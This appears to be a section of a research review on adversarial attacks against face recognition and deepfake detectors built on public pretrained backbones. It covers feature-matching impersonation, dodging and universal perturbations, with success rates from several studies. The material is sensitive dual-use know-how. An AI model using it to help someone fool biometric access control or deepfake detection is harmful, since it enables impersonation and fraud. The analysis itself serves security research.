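Better transfer also takes more computation. Each additional source model requires another gradient at every step, and the CVPR method requires two training runs before the attack begins. LowKey takes an average of 32 seconds per photograph on one consumer graphics card.

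Extra source models don't fully replace a larger perturbation. With a budget of 4 out of 255, Li and Shao's momentum attack from MobileFace dodged MobileNetV2 for 40% of pairs and ShuffleNet for 44%. Adding two more source models raised these rates to 57% and 58%. Doubling the budget instead, with MobileFace alone, raised them to 90% and 93%.

LowKey changes skin texture and adds visible spots. When Cherepanova and colleagues increased the penalty on visible changes, the average rank-50 accuracy of the four models left out of the ensemble rose from 3% to 22%. They suggest that fooling the best face recognition systems may be impossible without visible changes.

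## Face recognition built on a public pretrained backbone

Most of the tests so far used a target trained separately from the source models, so the attacker had to rely on weaknesses the models happened to share. If a developer builds a system on a network that anyone can download, the attacker already has part of the target. How much that helps depends on where the downloaded weights came from and how far later training changed them.

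### What an ImageNet-style backbone can mean

The phrase can refer to three different things:

- a design that became known through ImageNet, such as ResNet, which the developer trains on faces from random weights;
- a network that someone trained on ImageNet and the developer then trained on faces;
- a general-purpose encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP or Meta's DINOv2, which the developer adapts to faces. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 from unlabelled photographs.

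A developer who starts from ImageNet, CLIP or DINOv2 weights shares weights with the attacker's models, while one who only uses the ResNet architecture does not.

Chettaoui, Ozgur and colleagues (2026), in *IJCB-AFMFR 2026*, describe conventional face models as trained from scratch on face datasets. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes one such model, an IResNet-101 trained on the MS1MV2 face dataset. Both papers describe research models, so they don't show how many commercial systems are trained this way.

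Starting from ImageNet weights was more common in the early years of deep learning, according to Kim and colleagues. *One-to-many face recognition with bilinear CNNs* (2015) tested an ImageNet network both unchanged and after further training on faces. *Face Recognition Using Deep Multi-Pose Representations* (2016) started from ImageNet versions of AlexNet and VGG because its face collection, with 400,000 photographs of 10,500 people, was fairly small. The paper kept the weights of every layer except the last, then trained on faces. That reason is weaker now that collections such as MS1MV2 have 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people, but the practice hasn't disappeared. *Using Human-like Mechanism to Weaken Effect of Pre-training Weight Bias* (2023) froze a network's ImageNet layers and trained only the final layer to recognise faces.

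### Adapting CLIP and DINOv2

General encoders are a newer option, but they recognise faces poorly without adaptation. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) found that face-specific models performed far better than unadapted general ones, although combining the scores of both kinds improved accuracy.

The table shows when adapting an encoder improves accuracy. It gives averages over five verification tests in *FRoundation* (Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros, 2024), which compared small adapted encoders with a small vision transformer trained from scratch on the same faces.

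| Face photographs used in training | From scratch | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% | 82.6% |
| 82,000 (1,000 people) | 70.0% | 87.1% | 90.8% |
| 491,000 (10,000 people) | 88.6% | 90.9% | 92.1% |
| 5.8 million (85,000 people) | 96.2% | 92.0% | 93.8% |

Adaptation helped most when face photographs were scarce. With millions of them, the network trained from scratch did better. Larger versions of the three networks scored between 95.6% and 96.0% on the largest dataset, but ArcFace reached 97.1% with the same photographs. DINOv2 may have started so low because its makers blurred identifiable faces in its training images.

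A developer with plenty of face data therefore has little reason to start from a general encoder, but such data are getting harder to obtain. The organisers of the 2026 competition note that MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2 have been withdrawn or restricted. They asked teams to adapt CLIP using only computer-generated faces. Four of the 28 registered teams submitted valid entries, so this is still a small research area.

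The competition also shows how much accuracy a developer loses by leaving the encoder unchanged. The last column gives the share of genuine pairs that each model matched on IJB-C, a large and difficult test, at a false acceptance rate of one in 100,000.

| What training changed in CLIP | Average accuracy, five tests | Genuine pairs matched on IJB-C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.4% | 25.2% |
| Only the final projection layer | 91.4% | 55.8% |
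| Small matrices added to the attention layers | 93.6% | 76.7% |
| All weights | 95.5% | 87.4% |

The fully retrained model came from a competing team and also used a different head and different image alterations in training, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. But the pattern suggests that a frozen CLIP backbone is a poor basis for a system that must keep false matches rare.

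The added matrices in the third row come from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The developer places two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, beside a weight matrix *W* and trains only *A* and *B*. The layer then uses *W* + *BA*, which the developer can merge into a single matrix after training. In *FRoundation*, LoRA added 0.5 million weights to the smaller CLIP model's 86 million. Papers describe the original weights as frozen, which is true of *W*, but the added matrices change what the layers compute. In the rest of this section, a frozen backbone is one whose output for a given photograph stays exactly the same.

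### Why identical features must give identical answers

Suppose the company behind Anna's door downloads a backbone, freezes it, and trains a new final layer on photographs of its employees. Let *T*(*x*) be the features, the list of numbers that the last frozen layer produces for a photograph *x*, and let *H* be everything the company adds after that layer. The system's answer is *H*(*T*(*x*)). If a visitor finds a change δ that gives their photograph the same features as a photograph of Anna, then

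$$H\big(T(x_{\text{visitor}}+\delta)\big)=H\big(T(x_{\text{Anna}})\big)$$

The later layers receive the same numbers in both cases, so they produce the same output. The visitor doesn't need to know anything about *H*, including how many employees it covers or which photographs the company used to train it. If the system outputs an embedding instead of a name, the two embeddings are identical, with a cosine similarity of 1.

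Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) used this argument to build an attack in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*. The argument holds only if the frozen layers have the same weights and receive the same pixels in both copies, and the later layers receive nothing except the features. A system that crops or resizes photographs differently can break the match. A skip connection that starts before the last frozen layer and ends after it would also carry extra information past that layer. In ResNet-50, each block takes its input only from the block before, so the argument still holds if the attacker matches the output of a whole block.

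The attacker also has to know which backbone the developer used and where the frozen part ends. Wang and colleagues found a way to identify the backbone from a few test images when the developer had retrained only the final layer. They made images whose features were all close to zero on one candidate backbone. If the system used that backbone, its scores came almost entirely from the constants in its final layer and were unusually even.

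### When the features only nearly match

With a limited perturbation budget, the visitor will rarely reproduce Anna's features exactly. Suppose the new final layer is a weighted sum that gives each employee a score, with weights *w*ⱼ for employee *j*. Let *m*ⱼ be Anna's lead over employee *j* when the system sees her real photograph, and let *e* be the remaining difference between the visitor's features and hers. The system is certain to answer "Anna" if, for every other employee,

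$$\|e\|<\frac{m_j}{\|w_{\text{Anna}}-w_j\|}$$

If Anna's score is 6 points higher than a colleague's and their weights differ by a vector of length 2, a mismatch shorter than 3 cannot put the colleague ahead. A longer one could, depending on its direction. With several new layers, the result depends on how strongly those layers magnify the mismatch.

A system that compares embeddings can accept two faces as a match even when their embeddings are far apart. Suppose a company adds no layers to the backbone, rescales its embeddings to length 1, and accepts a match when their cosine similarity is above 0.3. The embeddings of two strangers usually have a cosine near 0, which puts them about 1.41 apart. They match once the distance is below 1.18, so a visitor trying to pass as someone else has to reduce the distance by only about a sixth. Because the public model is the whole target in this extreme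 case, the attack is an ordinary white-box attack.

A dodging attack is easier still, because the features only have to move far enough from the subject's own to change the answer.

### The face and iris experiments

Wang and colleagues used VGG-Face, a public 16-layer network trained on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people. They froze its first 15 layers and trained a new final layer to recognise 65 other celebrities, with 90 photographs of each. The system correctly identified the person in 98.6% of test photographs. Accuracy was only 75.9% when they let training change every layer, so freezing worked better with this little data.

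They attacked the system using only the public network. For each of 1,000 random pairs of photographs, they altered the first to bring its layer 15 features as close as possible to the second's. They limited the change with a measure of structural difference that follows human perception better than a cap on each pixel, and couldn't see the changes when they inspected the pictures. For the untargeted attack, where any wrong name counts as success, they tried five target photographs and kept the closest match.

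They repeated the test on a system that identified 1,000 people by their irises and was built on a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet. They also tested two other systems, one that recognised traffic signs and one that recognised flowers.

| System | Public backbone | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-Face (trained on faces) | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
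| Irises | VGG16 (ImageNet) | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 (ImageNet) | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | none | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The targeted results for faces and irises are strong evidence for the frozen-layer argument. The attacker had never seen the new final layer or the photographs used to train it, yet the model identified the altered picture as the chosen person more than nine times out of ten. Ordinary transferred attacks built on a single source model rarely produce a chosen wrong answer this reliably.

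The untargeted result for irises is less informative because almost any noise causes errors in that system. Randomly dropping 2% of the pixels lowered its accuracy from 88% to 52%.

The backbone in the face experiment had already been trained to tell people apart, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a face recogniser built on frozen ImageNet weights. The iris experiment comes closer because it used ImageNet weights for a task unrelated to everyday objects, and the attack worked just as well. Both systems chose from a fixed list of people, and the attacker needed a photograph of the target person.

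### Which layer the attacker matches

The attack's success depended heavily on which frozen layer's features the attacker matched, although in theory any frozen layer would work, because everything after it would then be identical too. In the face system, the targeted attack succeeded at least 88.4% of the time when Wang and colleagues matched layer 13 or later, but at most 1.2% of the time when they matched layer 10 or earlier. On irises, the rate fell below 40%.

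Their explanation is that early layers respond to simple parts of the picture, such as lines and edges. To match those responses, the attacker would almost have to turn the picture into the target photograph, which the limit on visible change rules out. Later layers discard much of this detail, so many different pictures can produce nearly the same features. Trying to match an early layer therefore leaves a larger mismatch than trying to match a later one, and the layers that follow can carry that mismatch through to the final output.

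On traffic signs, the success rate peaked at layer 10, the last frozen layer. It was lower at earlier layers, where a match is harder to achieve, and at later layers, which training had changed. This is expected if the attack depends on features that the two networks compute in the same way.

Wang and colleagues came close to testing this directly when they tried a defence that retrained the face system to move its features away from those of the public backbone. The success rate of targeted attacks fell from 92.6% to 30.9%, while the system's accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 95.7%. Untargeted attacks still succeeded 91.5% of the time, which fits the idea that dodging needs a much less exact match.

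### Why attacks on the public model's labels failed

An attacker could also alter pictures so that the complete public model, with its original final layer, mislabels them. Wang and colleagues tried this with a strong white-box attack. Fewer than 0.3% of the altered pictures fooled the new systems, even though any wrong answer counted as a success.

This is surprising at first, because the two networks share so many layers. But the gradient of any score depends on both the shared and the new part. Let *J* be the table of rates at which each feature responds to each pixel, and let *v* be the list of rates at which the score responds to each feature. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

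$$\nabla_x\,\text{score}=J^{\top}v$$

The two networks have the same *J* but a different *v*. An attack on the public model's labels uses the *v* of that model's final layer, which distinguishes 2,622 other people, so the attack may hardly affect the features that the new layer uses.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the public model computes only two features, and a photograph of Anna has the values (5, 1). The public model labels the photograph as one celebrity if the second feature is below 2 and as another if it is above 2. The company's new layer recognises Anna if the first feature is above 3. An attack on the public labels can raise the second feature to 2.1 and stop. This changes the public model's label, but the first feature is still 5, so the company's layer still recognises Anna. An attack that copies a stranger's features would change both values.

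The type of attack probably contributed as well. Wang and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's method, which looks for the smallest change that fools the source model and so leaves no margin for a model with a different final layer.

*Headless Horseman* (2020) had more success with labels. It froze a network trained on ImageNet, added a new final layer for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and computed perturbations using the original ImageNet labels. Its attack pushed each picture towards another label to which the ImageNet network already assigned a high probability, for up to 80 steps, with a perturbation budget of 8 out of 255. The CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate rose from 22.1% to 66.2%.

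Random noise of the same size raised the error rate to 44.4%, so about half of the increase required no knowledge of the backbone. The remaining 22 points show that labels can help an attack target shared features if it continues after the source model is fooled. The two results are hard to compare more closely because the tasks and the limits on the perturbation differ. *Headless Horseman* also gives the backbone as ResNet-50 in one place and ResNet-18 in another, though it states that the attacker and the target shared it.

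The same paper tested whether an attacker needs the final layer. It used separately trained ResNet-18 networks to compare ordinary label-based attacks with attacks that only moved a picture's features away from the average features of its class. With a perturbation budget of 8, the target's accuracy fell to 11.0% under the label-based attacks and 10.6% under the feature-based ones. Zhong and Deng had also found that attacks on face recognition work without the final layer, and that they transfer better than attacks that use it.

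### Attacking without a photograph of the target

Wang and colleagues' targeted attack needs a picture of the person to imitate. Rezaei and Liu (2020) removed this requirement in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*. They also froze VGG-Face and trained a new final layer, this time for 5 to 20 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild. Their attacker had only the public backbone and didn't know who those people were.

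VGG-Face's last frozen layer outputs 4,096 features. An ordinary face activates many of them moderately. Rezaei and Liu made images that gave one feature a very large value and kept the others near or below zero. Each person's score is then roughly that feature's value multiplied by the person's weight for it, so the person with the largest weight gets the highest score. Suppose the system recognizes only Anna and one colleague, and their weights are 0.02 and 0.01. With a feature value of 24, which is typical of the largest feature for a real face, their scores are 0.48 and 0.24, and softmax gives Anna a confidence of 56%. With a value of 1,000, the scores are 20 and 10, and her confidence is above 99.99%.

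With five people on the list, 87.8% of these images made the system identify one of them with more than 99% confidence. With 20 people, 79.2% did. Photographs of random strangers did so 12.6% of the time. The attacker can't choose whom the system will identify, but can try one feature after another. It took an average of 48 images to produce a match for all five people, and 413 for all 20.

The process that makes these images can start from a blank picture and has no perturbation budget, so the images need not look like normal photographs and are not adversarial perturbations in the usual sense. The attack is also easy to detect because it relies on unusually large feature values. The largest value Rezaei and Liu observed in real face photographs was 47, and when they limited feature values in their own images to 50, almost none worked.

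The weakness lies in the final layer as much as in the shared backbone. Making one value in the embedding huge would not help an attacker against a system that rescales each embedding to length 1 and compares directions. Rezaei and Liu's results therefore apply to systems that use a softmax layer to choose from a fixed list of people, and provide little evidence about the open-set systems that most face recognition now uses.

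### Attacks that ignore the later task

By 2026, researchers used the term "downstream-agnostic attacks" for attacks in which the attacker uses a public encoder without knowing what others will build on it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) presents a defence designed on the assumption that attackers can download the encoder and compute perturbations that transfer to any classifier built on it.

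Most of these attacks only try to cause some error. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to make the model give a chosen answer. They train a separate network to alter photographs so that the encoder gives them nearly the same features as one target picture. Once trained for that picture, the network can alter new photographs without a fresh search. Lei and colleagues call this the first targeted attack on pretrained encoders. Wang and colleagues had matched features to a target picture eight years earlier, but they optimised each photograph separately.

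They tested ten ResNet-18 encoders, each trained on CIFAR-10 by a different method. They froze the encoders and added classifiers for three collections of everyday objects and animals. Averaged over the ten encoders, the classifier gave the chosen answer for 61% to 100% of altered pictures, depending on which collections the attacker and the developer used. The lowest single result was 21%. With CLIP as the encoder, the averages ranged from 89% to nearly 100%.

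The attack also works without a classifier. Lei and colleagues used the encoders to search a gallery for similar pictures, which is closer to face search than classification is. The attack's average success rate, based on the ten closest results, was between 80% and 99.9%.

Even with the same encoder, an attack's success can depend on how it measures the closeness of features. The attack normally minimised the distance between two feature vectors. When Lei and colleagues made it match only their direction, using cosine similarity, the success rate on one encoder fell from 100% to zero. On another encoder and task, it rose from 73% to 100%. They suggest that cosine similarity misses differences in the vectors' length, which a classifier may use. A face recognition system that compares features by cosine similarity ignores length, so matching the direction could be enough to fool it.

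These tests used small pictures and few classes. A classifier with ten classes assigns every picture to one of them, so a picture whose features are only roughly near the target's can still get the target's label. A face system has to distinguish thousands of people and can reject a photograph that matches nobody. None of these attacks has been tried on a face recogniser built on frozen CLIP, DINOv2 or ImageNet weights. Lei and colleagues repeated their test on encoders that the developer had retrained along with the classifier, and the attack still usually worked.

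## What fine-tuning a pretrained backbone leaves in place

Copying a person's features works on a frozen backbone because the system and the public model compute the same features. If the developer fine-tunes every layer, the features no longer match. The flower classifier that Wang and colleagues attacked in 2018 started from ImageNet weights, but its training changed all 50 layers. The attack produced a chosen answer in 1.1% of attempts, compared with 92.6% on the frozen face system, and any wrong answer in 37.25%, compared with 100%. The results on the flower classifier were about equally poor whichever layer of the public model the attack used.

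Fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference, because the two systems also had different backbones, pretraining and tasks. A frozen flower classifier would have been a better comparison. Wang and colleagues trained one, but they attacked only the most accurate version for each task.

Fine-tuning is also not an option for every developer. With 50 photographs per person, training only a new final layer gave the face system 97.7% accuracy. Training the two layers before it as well reduced accuracy to 19.1%.

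### How a change in the weights affects a perturbation

Let *T*(*x*) be the public backbone's features for a photograph, *T*′(*x*) the features after fine-tuning, and *D*(*x*) = *T*′(*x*) − *T*(*x*) the shift that fine-tuning caused. A perturbation δ then moves the fine-tuned model's features by

$$T'(x+\delta)-T'(x)=\big[T(x+\delta)-T(x)\big]+\big[D(x+\delta)-D(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the movement the attacker achieved on the public model. The second is zero if fine-tuning shifted the original and altered photographs by the same amount, so even a large shared shift does not weaken the attack.

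Fine-tuning disrupts impersonation more easily than dodging. Suppose a visitor's altered photograph and Anna's real one both have the features (5, 1) on the public model. Fine-tuning moves Anna's to (6, 1) and the visitor's to (4, 3), which puts them 2.8 apart, perhaps too far for a match. Now suppose Anna wants to dodge, and her altered photograph is 5 away from her real one on the public model. If fine-tuning shifts one relative to the other by the same 2.8, they are still at least 2.2 apart, which may be enough. This fits the flower result, where the attack could still cause errors but hardly ever the specific errors the attacker wanted.

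*Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) compared features before and after fine-tuning in vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning changed an image's features less when the image carried a perturbation computed on the pretrained model than when it was clean. The features also changed less with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. A face model adapted from CLIP with LoRA might therefore inherit more of CLIP's weaknesses than a fully retrained one, though the experiment did not use faces.

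### Fragile patterns inherited from ImageNet

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, tested whether a fine-tuned model keeps the non-robust features of its starting point. They trained three versions of a ResNet-18 on each of seven image datasets: one from random weights, one from ImageNet weights with only a new final layer trained, and one from ImageNet weights with all layers fine-tuned. They attacked each version with full access to the model, using ten gradient steps and a perturbation limit of 0.5, presumably out of 255. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack for four of the datasets.

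| Images | From random weights | Only final layer trained | All layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs (37 breeds) | 60.6% → 40.2% | 86.5% → 3.4% | 89.8% → 15.7% |
| Cars | 74.5% → 53.6% | 41.9% → 0.1% | 81.3% → 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% → 57.3% | 78.5% → 0.0% | 95.5% → 1.3% |
| Printed letters | 100% → 99.9% | 59.6% → 0.0% | 99.9% → 2.9% |

Starting from ImageNet weights made the models more accurate on most collections but much easier to attack. Fine-tuning all layers reduced this vulnerability but did not remove it.

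The gap looks smaller under a stronger attack. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, run together so that a model doesn't appear robust just because one of them fails. Two are gradient attacks that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and one is a random search that needs no gradients. With the same budget, AutoAttack cut accuracy on the cats and dogs to 5.6% for the model trained from random weights and 1.0% for the fine-tuned one. On a collection of flowers, the fine-tuned model did better, with 11.4% against 3.5%. The models trained from random weights kept a large lead on CIFAR-10 (18.6% against 0.4%) and on the letters (99.7% against 0%). Much of their apparent robustness therefore came from the weakness of the first attack.

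These tests measure how fragile each model is, but not whether it shares the ImageNet model's weaknesses. To test for shared weaknesses, Zhang and colleagues used the ImageNet model to compute universal perturbations, single patterns that each fool a model on most images. Adding these patterns to the new images greatly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned models but hardly affected those trained from random weights, although both had the same design and task.

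One objection is that the fine-tuned models might be more sensitive to any pattern. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this when they divided the change in a model's features by the largest change to any pixel. On the letters, this ratio was about eleven times as high for an ImageNet model as for a model trained on letters. Testing a universal perturbation from an unrelated network would have helped to separate general sensitivity from inherited weakness.

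Another of their tests avoids this objection. They took a pattern that fooled the finished fine-tuned letter model and tried it on versions saved earlier in training. It worked almost from the beginning, before the network had learned much from the letters, so the weakness must have come with the ImageNet weights. The patterns also looked different from those for the model trained from random weights. One that made that model answer "A" contained visible edges of an A, while the corresponding pattern for the fine-tuned model looked like noise.

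Across the seven datasets, attacks tended to reduce accuracy more when the images looked less like ImageNet's. Aligned face crops look little like ImageNet photographs, so a face recogniser pretrained on ImageNet could be especially fragile. But face datasets can contain millions of images, so fine-tuning on them could replace more of the original features than it did in these experiments.

### Attacking the layers that change least

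Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, compared the weights of two ResNets and a vision transformer before and after fine-tuning and found that later layers changed more than early ones. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which are useful for almost any task, so these layers need little adjustment for a new one.

Ban and Dong used this to design a universal perturbation for models that don't exist yet. The attacker downloads the public model and looks for one pattern that makes an early layer respond as strongly as possible:

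$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\|T_k(x+\delta)\|^2\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i$$

Here *T*ₖ is the output of layer *k*, which is the first layer by default. The formula contains no labels, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the developer will use the model for. In the best version, the attacker also optimises the pattern on random noise images of varying brightness and contrast, because a developer's pictures may differ from ImageNet's in both.

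The pattern was tested on ten tasks, with a perturbation budget of about 13 out of 255. The table gives the fine-tuned models' average error rates.

| Pattern computed on the public model | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard universal perturbation, using labels | 43.9% | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| Strong early-layer response | 72.2% | 77.8% | 95.3% |
| Least effective pattern tested | 40.3% | 43.9% | 22.6% |

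Ban and Dong call these figures attack success rates, but they include every wrong answer, even those the model would have given without the pattern. Judging by the last row, ordinary mistakes probably account for no more than 22.6 points on the transformer, so the pattern itself caused most of the errors. This upper limit is much higher for the ResNets, whose results also varied widely between tasks, from 11% to 95% for ResNet-101.

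Attacks on the fine-tuned models worked best when they targeted early layers, whereas attacks on the public model with ImageNet pictures worked best on middle layers. Wang and colleagues had found early layers nearly useless, but their attacker had to reproduce the responses to a particular photograph, while Ban and Dong's only has to disturb them. Early layers may therefore help someone evade a fine-tuned face recogniser but be of little use for impersonation.

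### What the attacker needs to know

An attacker who has the public backbone could go further and imitate the developer, fine-tuning a copy in the hope that it will resemble the target. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, measured how much this helps. They started from 21 public backbones, mostly ResNet-50 and AlexNet networks with a few transformers, all pretrained without human labels. From these they trained 352 classifiers that differed in three respects:

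- whether training changed all the weights or only the new final layers;
- whether there were one or three new layers;
- which of four image collections they learned from.

One study attacked each classifier using others built on the same backbone, for a total of about 20,000 comparisons. Attacks suffered most when the attacker didn't know whether the developer had retrained the whole network or only the final layers. Not knowing the training images mattered less, and not knowing the number of new layers hardly mattered. Attacks on targets with only new final layers came close to white-box success. Full fine-tuning weakened the attacks substantially, and the attacker's other knowledge of such targets made almost no difference.

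Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that doesn't require fine-tuning a copy to imitate the target model. It uses only the public backbone and borrows the dodging objective from face recognition, altering a photograph so that it no longer matches the original. On average it beat nearly all the attacks made with fine-tuned copies, and it remained effective when the developer had retrained every layer. Attacks made with a fine-tuned copy may exploit features that only the copy uses, much as attacks on a public model's original labels exploit features specific to that model.

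In a further test on one ResNet-50 backbone, they trained pairs of classifiers whose training choices differed only in the number of images processed at a time. On average, attacks built on the backbone alone worked at least as well against the target as attacks built on its near-twin. The near-twins also started from the public backbone, so the attacker had its weights in both cases. The test therefore supports only the conclusion that an attacker who already has the backbone gains little from copying the rest of the developer's procedure. It does not, as they describe it, compare knowing the backbone's weights with knowing everything except the weights.

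Arakelyan and colleagues give weak evidence that the backbone attack outperforms strong query-based attacks. The method they compared it with could query the target only 10 times per picture, although they write that such methods typically need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries. Like Ban and Dong, they count pictures that the target would have got wrong without the attack. Their images show everyday objects, animals and flowers, not faces. Average transfer was lower on the more specialised pet and flower collections than on CIFAR-100, so the results may not carry over directly to a specialised task such as face recognition.

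### Sixty deepfake detectors

A 2026 study by Mamede and colleagues comes closer to face recognition. It examines deepfake detectors, which judge whether a picture of a face is authentic or AI-manipulated. They trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Three backbones are convolutional (ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4) and three are transformers (DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). Half the detectors started from ImageNet weights. For the other half, Mamede and colleagues first trained each backbone from random weights to recognise faces, using a margin loss related to ArcFace. They then fine-tuned all layers of every network on either one of four types of manipulation, such as face swapping, or all four together.

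The attacks had to make manipulated pictures pass as authentic within a perturbation budget of 8/255. One was AutoAttack without its second gradient attack, whose loss requires at least three classes. The other, CW-EOT, adapts Carlini and Wagner's method to a fixed budget and uses expectation over transformation, averaging over small rotations, shifts, resizing and added noise. It also aims to push the source detector's score past the threshold by a set margin. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detectors they were computed on.

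To measure the effect of shared pretraining, Mamede and colleagues hold the backbones and training sets fixed. The source might be a ResNet-34 trained on face swaps and the target a ViT trained on edited faces. Each has one version pretrained on ImageNet and one pretrained on face recognition, which makes four source-target pairs. They take the average success rate of the two pairs with the same pretraining and subtract the average of the two pairs with different pretraining. Each target version appears once in each average, so a target that is easy to fool from any source does not by itself create a difference. They then average the differences over all such comparisons, and measure the other factors in a similar way.

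| What source and target share | Gain under AutoAttack, in points | Gain under CW-EOT, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone design | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training set of the detector | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight gains are statistically significant, and their general order stayed the same when Mamede and colleagues left out any one backbone or training set. Fine-tuning every layer therefore did not remove the influence of pretraining.

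The shared property that appears to matter most differs between the two attacks. AutoAttack can exploit patterns that depend on exactly how a backbone samples the pixels, and these should transfer best to backbones of the same design. CW-EOT averages over shifts and rotations, which suppresses such patterns and may leave more of those that come from the training pictures. This explanation is plausible but untested, since Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients. CW-EOT's margin could also contribute to the difference.

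### Shared pretraining without shared weights

The simplest explanation for the effect of pretraining, copied weights, can apply only to detectors with the same backbone architecture. Two detectors that start from the same ImageNet ResNet-34 have identical initial weights, and fine-tuning may leave many of them nearly unchanged. A ResNet-34 and a ViT cannot start from the same weights, even if both were pretrained on ImageNet.

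The study's design makes it possible to check how much copied weights could explain. Six backbones and five training sets give 30 kinds of source and 30 kinds of target, or 900 combinations. In 30 of these, the source and target share both a backbone and a training set, so a pair that also had the same pretraining would be a detector attacking itself. Mamede and colleagues leave these 30 out. Of the remaining 870 comparisons, 120 are between detectors with the same backbone and 750 are between detectors with different backbones.

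If copied weights were the only cause, the gain in the 750 comparisons would average zero. To produce the overall gain of 21.25 points under CW-EOT, the other 120 would then need an average gain of

$$\frac{870\times21.25}{120}\approx154\ \text{points}$$

Copied weights cannot be the whole cause under CW-EOT, because the gain in the 120 comparisons would then have to average more than 100 points, and two success rates can't differ by that much. Even if the gain were 100 points in all 120, it would still have to average almost 9 points in the other 750. Under AutoAttack, the same calculation gives a required average of 68 points, which is high but possible, so it doesn't rule out copied weights as the whole cause there.

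Networks of different designs that pretrain on the same pictures for the same task probably learn some of the same fragile patterns and keep some of them through fine-tuning. Other differences between the two groups may also have contributed. Most of the detectors that started from ImageNet scaled their pixel values differently from those that started from face recognition, and Mamede and colleagues chose the two groups' training settings in different ways.

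The gain from sharing a backbone also combines two kinds of comparison. It comes from 90 comparisons between detectors of the same design. In 40 of them, the two detectors also had the same pretraining and so the same starting weights, while in the other 50 the starting weights differed. Mamede and colleagues don't report separate figures for the two groups, but others could calculate them from the results they released for every pair of detectors. Those figures would show how much an attacker gains from downloading the target's actual starting weights instead of a network of the same design with different weights.

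### An average source and the best of many

AutoAttack fooled a target detector 7.21% of the time and CW-EOT 19.52%, averaged over all other detectors as sources. These are the average success rates for an attacker who picks one source without knowing how it relates to the target.

Mamede and colleagues also measured how often at least one perturbed version of a picture fooled the target, whichever source and attack had produced it. The average rate was 96.37% when all other detectors were available as sources. It was still 64.48% when they excluded every source that had the target's backbone or whose training set contained all of the target's manipulated pictures.

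The difference between 19.52% and 64.48% comes partly from the number of attempts. Under the stricter rule, a target trained on one type of manipulation still has 30 possible sources (five other backbones, two kinds of pretraining and three other training sets). With two attacks, that makes 60 versions of each picture. A target trained on all four types has 40 sources, which makes 80 versions. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 1.7% per attempt would fool a target at least once in 60 tries for 64% of pictures. Real attempts are not independent, since some pictures are easier to attack than others, but the calculation shows how many weak sources can produce a high overall success rate.

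Even under the stricter rule, half of the eligible sources share the target's pretraining. The 64.48% is therefore not the success rate of an attacker who knows nothing about how the target was pretrained.

Which figure matters depends on whether the attacker can see the target's outputs. An attacker who can submit dozens of versions of a picture and keep the one that works may approach the higher figure. Someone who alters a photograph before posting it online has to choose one version without seeing how an unknown recognition system responds, so the average is a better guide. Mamede and colleagues are right that a low average does not prove a target robust, but the best-of-many rate is only an upper limit on the success rate of a single attempt.

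### How far the results apply to face recognition

Detectors and recognisers both process pictures of faces and can use the same backbones, and half of these detectors began as face recognition models. The study is therefore better evidence than experiments on cars or flowers that pretraining still affects transfer after fine-tuning has changed every layer. The effect could be much larger or smaller for recognisers.

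A detector gives one of two answers, and it may rely on faint traces that image generators leave. Adversarial noise could hide these traces more easily than it could change the cues to a person's identity. Many of the detectors also performed poorly on types of manipulation they had not been trained on. They averaged 75.3% on the mixture of all types, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. A weak detector may judge a picture correctly by only a small margin, which makes it easy to fool.

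The fine-tuning also differs. These networks were pretrained on face recognition or ImageNet and then fine-tuned for detection, while the developer of a recogniser would fine-tune an ImageNet network for recognition, perhaps with millions of photographs. Longer training on more data could remove more of the influence of pretraining. Mamede and colleagues trained each detector only once, so their results don't show how much transfer varies between training runs of the same kind.

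Other experiments test transfer to a face recogniser directly, but from a network trained for a different task. In *Transferability Analysis of an Adversarial Attack on Gender Classification to Face Recognition*, Rezgui and Bassit (2021) computed one-step sign perturbations on a network that classified people's gender. The perturbations also worked against a face recogniser that was trained independently but used the same VGG16 architecture.

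*Transferability analysis of adversarial attacks on gender classification to face recognition* (2022) extended the test to ResNet-50 and to a second attack, which uses a denoising network. The one-step attack transferred when both photographs being compared had perturbations of the same strength, but the second attack did not transfer. This failure is useful for privacy because a person could hide their gender from a classifier while a face recogniser still identified them.

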